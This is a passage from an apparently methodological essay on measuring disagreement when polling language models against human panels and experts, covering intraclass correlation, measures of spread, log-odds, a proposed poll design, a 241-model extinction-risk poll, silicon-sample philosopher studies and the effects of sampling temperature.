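With ρ = 0.54 and a thousand runs of one model, the formula gives 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.54), or about 1.85. These runs estimate the average across models only as precisely as single runs of about 1.85 models picked at random. Five runs give 1.58, and no number of runs can raise the result above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.85. The thousand runs measure that one model's average almost perfectly, but not the average across models. If the question is about that model alone, the formula doesn't apply and all thousand runs count.

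Such low numbers are common. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark, depending on the model and the prompt.

Runs give more information when an analyst spreads them over many models. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, calculate this effect for models that stand in for human test subjects, and the same algebra applies here. If λ is the within-model variance divided by the between-model variance, then n models with K runs each give as much information as n / (1 + λ/K) models whose averages are known exactly. At Kauk's ICC, λ is 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, so thirty models with one run each are equivalent to about 16 such models. Five runs each raise this to about 26,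 and ten runs to about 28, so most of the gain comes from the first few repeats.

An ICC from one question may not hold for another. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that differences between them explained 49% of the variance in recognition accuracy but only 4% in relatedness ratings. Six models are too few for precise figures, but the gap is large enough that a question about interpretability needs its own ICC instead of Kauk's 0.54.

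The effective number measures how precisely we know an average. Variety of opinion has to be read from the between-model variance, so a high effective number doesn't mean there are many different views. Suppose every model had the same average and the runs varied around it. The ICC would be zero, and a thousand runs of one model would count as a thousand respondents. That count is correct for estimating the average, because any model would be as good as any other, but there would still be only one view among the models.

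Researchers also apply the same formula to different models with correlated verdicts. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' verdicts were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, although part of that correlation may come from models being right about the same packages. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) instead uses the correlation between models' errors, which requires knowing the right answers.

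### Four measures of spread

Once the unit is settled, there are several ways to measure the spread of answers. The standard deviation is the most common. Another is the width of the middle 90%, which is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Entropy, which Chen and colleagues used for the variety of research ideas, measures how evenly the answers fall across the options. The mean pairwise difference is the average gap between two respondents picked at random. The table applies all four to invented sets of answers on the scale from −5 to +5.

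| Answers | Standard deviation | Middle 90% | Entropy (bits) | Mean pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 11 points | 3.16 | 10 | 3.46 | 3.64 |
| Two equal camps at −3.16 and +3.16 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| Half at 0, half at +1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 96% at +2, 4% at −5 | 1.37 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

The even spread and the two camps have the same standard deviation, though they are very different kinds of disagreement. (Nobody can answer 3.16 on a scale of whole numbers, but the standard deviation is the same if six in seven people in one camp choose 3 and the rest choose 4, while the other camp splits the same way between −3 and −4.) For example, the forum readers' answers on whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering had a standard deviation of 3.1. An even spread could have produced that figure, but CaML describes the plotted votes as two opposing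 camps.

The middle 90% completely misses the small minority in the last row. Its other weakness is that in a panel of 14, the width depends almost entirely on the lowest and highest answers, because 5% of 14 people is less than one person.

Entropy does distinguish the even spread from the two camps, but it doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. It is 1 bit both for two camps more than six points apart and for people split between 0 and +1. It also tends to be too low in small groups, because some options go unchosen by chance.

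The mean pairwise difference is easy to explain and is less affected by a few extreme answers than the standard deviation. But in the two-camp case it is 3.16, even though half of the pairs agree exactly and the other half are 6.32 points apart. No single number can replace a plot of the answers, so a study should publish the full distribution along with whichever measure it uses.

### Probabilities near zero

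The measured spread of probabilities also depends on the scale. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for AI-caused extinction, 0.38% and 3%, are less than three percentage points apart, but the second is about eight times the first. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), reflect that eightfold difference better. In log-odds, 0.38% and 3% are 2.1 apart, as are 50% and 89%, while 40% and 43%, which are a similar number of percentage points apart, differ by only 0.12.

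A group whose answers are all near zero will therefore appear to agree when spread is measured in percentage points, even if its members' answers differ by factors of ten. Percentage points are useful when the size of the gap between people's probabilities matters, for example when weighing drawbacks against benefits, while log-odds are useful for judging how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's view.

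A serious drawback of log-odds is that an answer of exactly 0% becomes minus infinity. The analyst has to replace it with a value such as 0.1% or 1%, and the choice can change the spread a lot when many people answer 0%. Kauk could relate the models' estimates to price and release date on this scale because no averaged estimate was exactly 0% or 100%. Human answers often are, so a comparison using log-odds should show the result for more than one replacement value.

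### Testing whether two spreads differ

The Brown–Forsythe test checks whether the spread of answers differs between groups by more than chance would explain. It replaces each answer with its distance from its group's median, then tests whether the average distance differs between groups. Using the median instead of the mean makes the test more reliable when answers are lopsided, as estimates of the probability of disaster usually are.

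One of the two earlier groups of five answered 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, and the other answered 0%, 1%, 2%, 7% and 40%. The average distance from the median is 1.2 points in the first group and 9.2 in the second. Nearly all of that difference comes from the one person who answered 40%, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.3, which is no evidence of a real difference. Larger groups would give a clearer answer.

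The test assumes that the answers within each group are independent. Counting a thousand runs of one model as a thousand respondents would make almost any difference look significant. Using one value per model is much better, although models from the same developer may still give similar answers. The result also depends on the scale, so two groups can differ in spread when answers are measured in percentage points but not when they are measured in log-odds.

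A panel of 14 also gives only a rough estimate of the spread of opinion in the wider population. The panel's answers on interpretability had a standard deviation of 2.6. If opinion in that population follows a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.2. If it is flatter, as it may well be on a scale with fixed ends, the interval is closer to 1.9 to 3.3. The standard deviation of 30 models would have to be below about 1.7 before a standard test that assumes bell-shaped answers could distinguish it from the panel's 2.6. Comparisons with the panel can therefore help to detect only large differences in spread.

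### A design for polling models

To compare models with CaML's panel on its 14 statements, a researcher could take three models from each of ten developers, write ten wordings of each statement, and run each wording five times. This would take 30 × 10 × 5 × 14 = 21,000 calls. Kauk paid about $35 for 3,330 calls, and at that rate the poll would cost about $220.

| Factor | Number | What it identifies |
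|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | Differences between families |
| Models per developer | 3 | Differences between models in one family |
| Wordings per statement | 10 | Shifts that affect all models, and shifts that affect only some |
| Runs per wording | 5 | Variation in one model's answers to an identical prompt |
| Statements | 14 | Which questions divide the models, and whether they are the ones that divide people |

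Each statement gets 1,500 calls, but they don't reduce every source of error equally. The variance of the average answer is roughly:

family/10 + model/30 + wording/10 + (model × wording)/300 + run/1,500

Here each word stands for the variance of that term, and an interaction between family and wording would add its variance divided by 100. Doubling the number of runs halves only the last term, which is usually the smallest. In Messing's safety data, for example, moving from one judge and one prompt to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

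The five runs per wording are there to measure the spread, and would be wasteful if only the average mattered. It takes at least two runs per wording to separate run noise from a model's particular reaction to a wording, and five give a fair picture of how a single answer can vary. Messing recommends running a small pilot that crosses all the factors before deciding how many of each to use. A pilot with ten models, four wordings, three runs and three statements would take 360 calls and cost less than $4. If it showed hardly any run noise, the researcher could use fewer runs and more models.

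The number of models is harder to increase. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual statistical corrections, and reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Lin suggests 20 or more models for stable variance estimates, though no single cut-off is safe in all cases, and would treat results from fewer than five as purely descriptive. Thirty models are adequate for estimating the spread between models. The estimate for families rests on only ten developers, so a measured standard deviation of 1.0 between families would be compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 1.8.

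One could instead take a single model from each of 30 developers. That would measure differences between developers better, but it couldn't show how much models from one developer differ. Either way, the models are not a random sample. Messing treats models as a fixed set for this reason, which limits conclusions to the models tested. Extending them to language models in general requires assuming that the tested models are typical.

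All ten wordings should express the same claim and use the same answer format and reasoning level. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in some of them would change the task, so Messing would treat it as a separate factor. One wording should be the original statement, because that is the only version people saw.

Run noise can also disappear for technical reasons. Some software stores a model's reply and returns it when it receives the same prompt again, and Lin advises switching this off. Nguyen and Ahmad queried Claude Sonnet 4.6 at fully deterministic settings and recorded zero run noise on every question, which they treat as a lower bound. Lin also recommends recording the exact model version and the date, because providers update their models without notice.

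### Matching the human answers

The models need the same −5 to +5 scale as the panel and the same explanation of its points. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) ran one round of CaML's polls and explained in the comments that full agreement meant "definitely true" and 30% disagreement meant "probably not". One voter thought that robust alignment has nothing to do with current pretraining, so he neither agreed nor disagreed that it requires intervention during pretraining. Tidmarsh replied that this view should count as strong disagreement, so the same belief could become a 0 or a −5. CaML also added clarifications after feedback from the panel, so the forum readers saw explanations that the panel had not. Models compared with the panel should get the text without those clarifications.

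Even with identical instructions, a +3 from a model may not mean the same thing as a +3 from a person. Lin requires evidence that both groups use a scale the same way before anyone compares their average scores. Such evidence normally comes from several questions on one topic, and one rating per statement can't provide it. The same doubt applies to spread, since a group that avoids the ends of the scale will look more united than it is.

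Each person answered each statement once, so each model should also contribute the answer from a single run. Averaging several runs reduces the random variation in a model's answer, while a person's single answer still includes the effects of mood or hasty reading. At an ICC of 0.54, the standard deviation of five-run averages is about 80% as large as that of single answers. Kauk compared five-run averages with researchers' single answers, so averaging accounts for a small part of the difference in spread.

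A fairer procedure is to pick 14 of the 30 models at random, take one run of the original wording from each, and compute the standard deviation. Repeating this several thousand times shows the range of spreads that panels of 14 models produce, and the researcher can check where the human panel's 2.6 falls in that range. Asking the human panel again a few months later would show how much of its spread is noise.

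Finally, the comparison should treat unsure respondents the same way in both groups. CaML's polls had no separate option for people who were unsure, so they may have skipped a statement or chosen the middle. One forum commenter wrote that she didn't know enough to agree or disagree with a statement, and another wrote "I don't know". Models can also refuse to answer. Nguyen and Ahmad leave the noise undefined when a model gives too few valid answers, so that refusals aren't counted as perfect stability.

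Recording "unsure" as 0 can shrink the measured spread. If five people answer −3 and five answer +3, the standard deviation is 3.0. Adding four unsure people as zeros lowers it to 2.5, though no one's opinion has changed. A new poll should give both people and models an "unsure" option and report how many chose it. For existing polls, the researcher can compute the human spread with and without the zeros and see whether the comparison with the models changes. This is possible for at least the interpretability statement, because CaML plotted the panel's 14 individual answers to it.

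## Direct comparisons of models with experts

No one has carried out the full design above, but Kauk has run a much simpler version using one question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the general one about extinction or disempowerment, in its exact words. Other studies have told models to play particular philosophers or physicists and compared their answers with those of the real people. In both kinds of study, models vary less than people do, but the two kinds measure different things.

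### One question put to 241 models

Kauk reached the models through OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers. After reading 344 catalogue descriptions, Kauk kept the general-purpose models and dropped 95 others, mostly specialised models for uses such as coding and role-play. Each call was one message in English, with no web access and no system prompt (the standing instructions that usually tell a chatbot how to behave), at each provider's default temperature. Kauk called every model five times at every reasoning setting it offers, from no reasoning to maximum effort. About 97% of the calls produced a valid answer and most of the failures were technical, so refusals can't have hidden much disagreement.

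Each reply had to contain a best estimate between 0 and 1, a 90% interval, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. To compare the models with researchers, Kauk averaged the five estimates each model gave at its default reasoning setting.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
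| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models have twice the researchers' median but a lower mean. About one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more, while only about one model in twenty was above 15.8%.

By the formula in the first section, disagreement between respondents makes up 39% of the researchers' total uncertainty and 2% of the models'. The rest is each respondent's own uncertainty.

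The researchers answered three years before the models did, which may explain some of the difference in medians. In AI Impacts' December 2024 wave, the researchers' median was also 10%, but their mean was still well above it, so many of them gave high answers.

### Single runs instead of averages

Each researcher answered once, so the models' five-run averages understate their spread by comparison. The ICC of 0.54 shows by how much. If V is the variance of single answers, then 0.54V comes from stable differences between models and 0.46V from variation between runs. Averaging five runs leaves the stable part alone and divides the rest by five:

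variance of five-run averages = 0.54V + 0.46V/5 = 0.632V

The standard deviation of the averages is therefore √0.632, or 0.795, times that of single answers. Dividing 4.6 by 0.795 gives about 5.8 points for single answers. The researchers' 23.0 points is still about four times as large, down from five times before the correction.

This estimate assumes that the ICC applies to the models at their default settings. Kauk calculated the ICC over 648 combinations of model and reasoning setting, so models with many settings counted more. For 43 of the models, the value is an average of two settings because OpenRouter lists no default. Allowing for this leaves the estimate at about 5.8 points. The ICC's confidence interval, from 0.46 to 0.62, gives estimates from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

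The conclusion doesn't depend much on any of this. Even if the ICC were zero and all the variation came from runs, single answers would have a standard deviation of √5 × 4.6, or 10.3 points, which is less than half the researchers' figure. Nobody has measured how much a researcher's answer would change if asked again, but such noise is unlikely to explain the gap either, because it would have to make up about 97% of the variance in the researchers' answers for their stable differences to be as small as the models'.

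The researchers' answers are also more spread out than the models' on a log-odds scale. The middle 90% of the models' answers spans 1.6. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers spans 5.4 if 0% is treated as 1%, and 7.8 if it is treated as 0.1%, so the researchers' range is three to five times as wide.

Kauk's Brown–Forsythe test of the two spreads gave a p-value below 0.001. The test assumes that the 241 models are independent. If they carried only as much information as 33 independent respondents, one for each developer, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would extend to about 6 points, or somewhat higher for single runs, which is still far below 23.

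### How the models differed from one another

Newer models agree with each other more than older ones do. The estimates of the newer half, released on or after 5 March 2026, have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for the older half. Kauk also fitted a curve of spread against release date, which implies that the spread falls by a little over a third per year. More consistent answers between runs could explain only a small part of this. Variation between runs makes up about 15% of the variance of five-run averages, and removing all of it from the older models would lower their standard deviation only from 5.5 to about 5.1, unless their answers were much noisier than average.

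Release date had no clear effect on the estimates themselves, but the upper ends of newer models' 90% intervals were higher. Newer models' estimates are closer together even though each model's stated uncertainty is greater. Zarnowitz and Lambros warned economists against treating agreement among forecasters as a sign of confidence, and the same warning applies here.

More expensive models gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. This six-point difference is about half the width of the range covering the middle 90% of models' estimates, so a fair amount of their small disagreement is associated with price. Kauk uses price as a rough proxy for capability, but expensive models may differ from cheap ones in other ways, such as how developers train them to talk about AI risk.

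Models from Chinese developers gave higher estimates than American ones, with odds about 1.25 times as high, which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. The evidence is weak, because a test for differences in estimates among the three regions (the United States, China and elsewhere) gave a p-value of 0.069. Upper bounds differed more clearly by region. Models with public weights answered much like the others.

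More reasoning barely changed the average estimate but widened the intervals. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum. Longer reasoning could still have moved individual models away from their first guesses, since the average would hide such movement if some models went up and others down. The spread between models at each reasoning level would reveal it, and can be checked in Kauk's published data.

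The models agreed even more on the cause than on the probability. At default settings, 88% of answers were "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI systems. Competitive pressure between companies or countries got 10%, organisational failures 1%, and malicious use almost nothing. Kauk shuffled the order of the causes for each call, so their position in the list can't explain the agreement. But the four causes come from a separate overview of AI risks, not the 2023 survey, so there are no researchers' answers to compare with the models'. The question may also favour loss of control, because it is easier to picture an AI permanently disempowering humanity than a criminal or a careless company doing so.

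### One prompt and a famous survey

All of these results come from a single prompt, so they don't show that models would also give 10% with other prompts. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal poll by a commercial AI vendor, five models chose among eight bands of probability. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 chose 26–50%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast chose 1–10%. The question was specifically about superintelligent AI, and it compared disempowered humans to pet cats. Five models are far too few to estimate a spread, but three of them chose a band entirely above Kauk's middle 90%.

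Using the survey's exact words makes the comparison with researchers fair, but the question and its published answers may have been in the models' training data. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations contained words such as "survey", "poll", "expert" or "researcher". This is a rough measure of reliance on the survey, because it counts explanations that merely mention that experts disagree and misses answers that drew on the survey without mentioning it. The reply format also put the probability before the explanation, so a model that did no reasoning first produced its number before any justification.

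Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Poll* told about 50 models to reason for themselves instead of repeating someone else's estimate. Grok 4 still cited the 2023 survey to support its own answer of 10%, giving the survey's median as 10% and its 90% range as roughly 2% to 30%. The median was 10% on the question about losing control of AI, but on the question that Kauk used it was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers reached 70%. Grok 4's range was therefore far too narrow to reflect the experts' disagreement. This is only one answer, but it shows that an instruction to think independently may not stop a model from relying on other people's estimates.

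### Models that play philosophers

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers produced by a model told to play particular people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested whether such a sample preserves the disagreements among philosophers, who are known for disagreeing. They collected the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their answers to the 100 questions of the PhilPapers survey, which covers subjects from free will to the existence of God. Each prompt told a model where one philosopher worked, where and when they had earned their PhD, and their areas of specialisation and interest. The model then answered the questions as that philosopher.

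Shi and Haupt coded the answers from 0 ("reject") to 1 ("accept") in steps of 0.25. They calculated the variance of the answers to each question, then averaged the variances. The average for the real philosophers was 0.062, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about one step on the scale.

| Model | Average variance | Human variance as a multiple | Human standard deviation as a multiple |
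|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The standard deviations can be compared with Kauk's. Real philosophers' answers spread 1.2 to 1.5 times as widely as the simulated ones, while researchers' answers on extinction spread about four times as widely as the models'. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 10 questions, including whether there is any philosophical knowledge.

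Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, so each profile gets one answer and all the variation comes from differences between profiles. But real philosophers with similar profiles disagree. In the full 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, the strongest correlation between any background feature and any view was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in that view. Several features together would explain more, but probably not most of it. Even a model that made the best possible guess for every profile would therefore show less variety than real philosophers, so the temperature setting partly explains the low variance.

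### Specialists who agree too much

The models also exaggerated how closely a philosopher's specialism predicts their views. In the 2020 survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but this gap averaged 69 points in the models' answers. Some links are strong in the survey too. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% accepted or leaned towards theism, 61 points more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this pattern.

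Other links between specialism and opinion seem to be made up. The biological view of personal identity is that a person is a biological organism and stays the same person as long as that organism lives. In four models' answers, philosophers of biology were about 43 points more likely than others to hold this view, perhaps because the names of the specialism and the view are similar. The 2020 survey found no significant difference. In GPT-5.1's answers, the correlation between the two was 0.93, so the specialism almost completely predicted the answer.

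Temperature 0 could also produce some of this exaggeration. If a model correctly gave specialists a 60% chance of holding a view and everyone else a 40% chance, always choosing the more likely answer would turn those figures into 100% and 0%. A link in the wrong direction is harder to explain. In three models' answers, philosophers of biology were about 66 percentage points less likely to hold the rival, psychological view of personal identity, while those in the sample of 277 were 4 points more likely to hold it. However, fewer than five of the 277 had the relevant specialisms, so we can't tell from the sample what such specialists think. Shi and Haupt acknowledge this and rely on the larger survey for support.

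The human data is also sparse, because the philosophers answered only 19% of the questions on average, which left about 53 answers per question. If people tend to skip questions they have no firm view on, the remaining answers will be more extreme and more varied than the whole profession's opinions. The models answered for many of the people who had skipped a question, which would widen the difference in variance between the philosophers and the models. It would be fairer to compare variances only where both the real philosopher and the simulated one gave an answer.

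### Training on real answers

Shi and Haupt also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 real answers from 226 philosophers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour one over the other. Each pair was a philosopher's answer and its opposite.

After fine-tuning, the average variance of the model's answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher gave the same answer. Processing may have removed some variety, because the model more often answered with a combination of views, which was not an option. The share of unusable replies rose from 6.1% to 10.6%.

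People's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, those who think the mind is physical also tend to be atheists. Fine-tuning moved the overall mix of strong and weak correlations in the model's answers 60% closer to the human mix, but most of them were still between the wrong pairs of questions. The pair-by-pair match with the human correlations rose only from 0.064 to 0.083, where 1 would be perfect. Training on a varied group of people therefore doesn't guarantee varied answers, though a method other than DPO, or more data, might do better.

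An earlier study, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), found a similar pattern with a much older model. It had GPT-3.5-turbo play 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. The model's average ratings differed from the real averages by only 8 to 9 points, but the human standard deviations were larger by about 15 points for physicists and 12 for philosophers. People's ratings were often spread evenly over the scale or concentrated at one end, while the model's peaked in the middle of its range.

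Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the two populations hold very similar views. Their average answers are similar, but the model's answers vary much less than the humans' do. The study avoids a weakness of Kauk's, because the model was released before the human survey and can't have memorised the results. A model's answers can evidently be too uniform even when it has never seen the survey.

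### A model's own view and a simulated expert

When Kauk asks for a probability, each model gives its own, so the spread shows how much the models differ from one another. In a silicon sample, a single model simulates all the respondents, and the prompt gives them different backgrounds. The spread then shows how much the model predicts that people with different backgrounds disagree, or at least how much its answers change with the background.

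GPT-4o's answers about God show that a model's stated opinion can differ greatly from the opinions it attributes to experts. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal forum experiment, asked five models how they would answer 40 philosophical questions "if you had opinions on them", and GPT-4o chose atheism. But when Shi and Haupt had GPT-4o play philosophers, it tended to make the specialists in philosophy of religion theists, with a correlation of 0.89. These results are consistent, because a person can be an atheist and still know what most philosophers of religion believe.

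The five models in the forum experiment agreed on several questions that divide philosophers. All chose physicalism about the mind, moral realism, and the view that free will is compatible with determinism. They split on others, including which general theory of ethics is right. Each model answered only once, and all five are now old, so these results are only illustrative.

A narrow spread also means different things in the two cases. A silicon sample is supposed to reproduce the answers of particular people, so it fails if its answers vary less than theirs. Models asked for their own estimates have no such target. If 241 models all put the risk at 10%, they may be wrong, but they haven't misrepresented anyone unless they also report that experts agree. A model could even give the same estimate of its own every time and still simulate a divided panel perfectly. Shi and Haupt's results therefore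 can't confirm Kauk's, even though both find less variety among models.

A researcher could connect the two by asking the same models to state their own probability of extinction and then to answer the same question as a series of AI researchers with different backgrounds. If the simulated researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, as real researchers' answers do, the model would have information about the disagreement that its own answer doesn't reflect. If the simulated answers all stayed near 10%, the model would probably lack information about how much researchers disagree.

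It is also uncertain whether the opinion a model gives as its own reflects anything stable inside it. Kauk notes that a model's outputs are not beliefs, and developers may have trained their models to sound moderate on sensitive subjects. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, tries to address this problem with list experiments, which social scientists use when people may be unwilling to answer honestly. In some runs the model receives a list of harmless statements, and in others it receives the same list with a sensitive statement added. It reports only how many statements it agrees with, not which ones. The difference between the two average counts estimates how often the model agrees with the sensitive statement. The same method could test whether models rate the risk of extinction higher or lower when asked indirectly than when asked directly, for example by adding "the risk is above 20%"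 to the list.

### The missing poll on technical questions

No published study appears to have asked models about technical cruxes in alignment and compared their answers with experts'. These cruxes include whether advanced models will scheme (pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others), whether interpretability tools will detect scheming, and whether models can be made to accept correction and shutdown (corrigibility). CaML polled only people. Kauk's question about causes comes closest, because 88% of the models' answers named loss of control, but there are no human answers to compare them with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares human experts with simulated ones on nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, but its estimates concern what criminals and states could do with AI, not whether an AI would deceive its developers.

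Existing studies imply very different results for such a poll. When CaML's panel was asked whether deceptive AIs can hide from interpretability tools, its answers had a standard deviation of 2.6. If people's answers spread four times as widely as models', as they do on extinction, the models' standard deviation would be about 0.65. With the ratios from the philosophy study, it would be between 1.7 and 2.2. Researchers polling 30 models could easily distinguish 0.65 from the panel's 2.6, but they would usually miss the smaller difference implied by the philosophy study.

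## How sampling temperature changes the measured spread

Part of the spread in a model's answers comes from the sampling temperature, which the researcher or the provider sets. Raising the temperature makes less likely answers more common, so within-model variance goes up even though the model's weights stay the same. A comparison with CaML's panel therefore depends on how much of the models' spread comes from temperature.

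### The formula

Suppose a model gives option i a probability of p at temperature 1. At temperature T, its probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1/T:

probability of option i at temperature T = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all options j)

Suppose three options have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent 1/T is 2, so we square the probabilities to get 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum gives about 91%, 7% and 2%. At T = 2 we take square roots instead, which gives about 52%, 28% and 20%. The entropy is 0.51 bits at T = 0.5, 1.16 bits at T = 1 and 1.47 bits at T = 2. The maximum for three options is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

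Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so services always pick the most probable token at that setting. At very high temperatures, all the options become almost equally likely. If a model gives every option some probability, and one option more than any other, a researcher can therefore set the entropy of its one-token answers almost anywhere between zero and the maximum by changing the temperature.

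The same is true of the standard deviation on CaML's scale from −5 to +5. Suppose a model's most likely rating of the interpretability statement is +2, and each further step away from +2 is 60% as likely as the one before. If each rating is a single token, the formula gives these results:

| Temperature | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | +1.8 | 1.6 |
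| 1 | +1.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | +1.1 | 2.6 |

At temperature 2, the model's standard deviation equals the panel's. This match is not evidence that the model's views are as varied as the panel's, because the researcher could have matched almost any other standard deviation by choosing another temperature. Raising the temperature also spreads the model's answers more evenly across the scale, which moves their average towards zero, the midpoint. High temperatures can therefore make different models' averages look more alike while making each model's own answers more varied.

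Changing the temperature never changes which of two ratings is more likely, so a distribution with a single peak at +2 can't develop a second peak. This is another reason to compare full distributions and not just standard deviations.

A higher temperature would also do little to fix the comparison on extinction. If the averages of Kauk's models stayed the same, the variance between runs would have to be more than 30 times as large for single answers to vary as much as the researchers' answers did. All of the added spread would be noise around nearly the same averages.

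### Models that reason first

The formula applies to one token. When a model reasons before it answers, temperature acts on every token of the reasoning, and the effect on the final answer can be quite different from what the formula predicts for a single token.

Suppose a model begins its reasoning about the interpretability statement in one of two ways. At temperature 1, it starts from recent progress in interpretability in 60% of runs, and in 40% of those it then agrees that deceptive AIs can hide. In the other 40% of runs it starts from the ways an AI could hide, and it then agrees in 95% of those. Overall, it agrees in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 62% of runs.

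The model draws its opening first and then its answer, and temperature affects each draw separately. At T = 0.5, it starts from recent progress 69% of the time and agrees after that opening only 31% of the time, so overall agreement falls to 52%. At T = 0, it always starts from recent progress and always disagrees, which reverses its usual answer. Applying the formula directly to the final answers would wrongly predict that agreement rises to 73% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0.

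Real reasoning involves far more than two draws. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested how many identical items a model can count accurately. In one of their tests, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 1,800 reasoning tokens per question. Nobody can calculate the effect of changing the temperature over 1,800 draws from a formula, so it has to be measured by running the model at several settings.

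Requesting temperature 0 doesn't reliably remove variation between runs. In Akimitsu (2026), *Wrong and More Confident*, 38 models answered graduate economics problems five times each at a requested temperature of 0. On average, the final answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times over the five runs. When a problem contained a misleading irrelevant passage, models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models switched between answers. Some of this variation may come from models that ignore the temperature setting.

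But a model's answers can vary between runs even when it accepts the temperature setting. Dai and Fan measured the counting limit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times at temperature 0 and got 370 three times, 407 once and 424 once. Nguyen and Ahmad found no variation between runs when they gave the same model survey questions. Output length may explain the difference, because Sonnet 4.6 tends to write out its counting in prose. Tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and this close a choice comes up many more times in a long text than in a survey rating.

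### What experiments found

The clearest test of temperature used word associations, where the task is to give the first word that comes to mind. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, gave three models 490 cue words, 100 times each, at four temperatures. They compared the results with a dataset of responses from about 100 people per word. The table shows the average number of different answers per cue word.

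| Respondent | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 14.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| People | 38.4 | | | |

Mistral came close to the human figure at temperature 2, and a slightly higher setting would probably have matched it. But it gained variety mostly by adding words that people rarely or never associate with the cue. Rodriguez and colleagues scored each answer by how common it was among the human participants. People's answers averaged 1.67, while Mistral's fell from 1.62 at temperature 0.3 to 0.63 at temperature 2.

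Temperature hardly changed Qwen's answers. For the cue "beach", it answered "sand" in all 100 runs at temperature 1, compared with 47% of people. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the high probability Qwen assigns to its first choice. Temperature 2 takes the square root of the odds between two options, so odds of 999 to 1 become about 32 to 1, and the more likely option is still chosen 97% of the time. They suggest that larger models give more uniform answers, but with three models from three developers, the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of different training.

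In Santurkar and colleagues' study, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. If a model puts 99% on one option and 1% on the next one along the scale, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the split to 91% and 9%. The standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.3 of a step on the scale, which is still very small.

Temperature had a weaker effect on answers to actual survey questions than on Mistral's answers. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had Microsoft's Phi-3 answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as members of ten demographic groups, such as Germans or conservatives, and drew 500 answers to each question. The average variance rose only from 0.068 at temperature 0.6 to 0.078 at temperature 1, on a scale where answers split evenly between the two ends would score 0.25. In the invented example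 with a peak at +2, the same temperature change would nearly double the variance.

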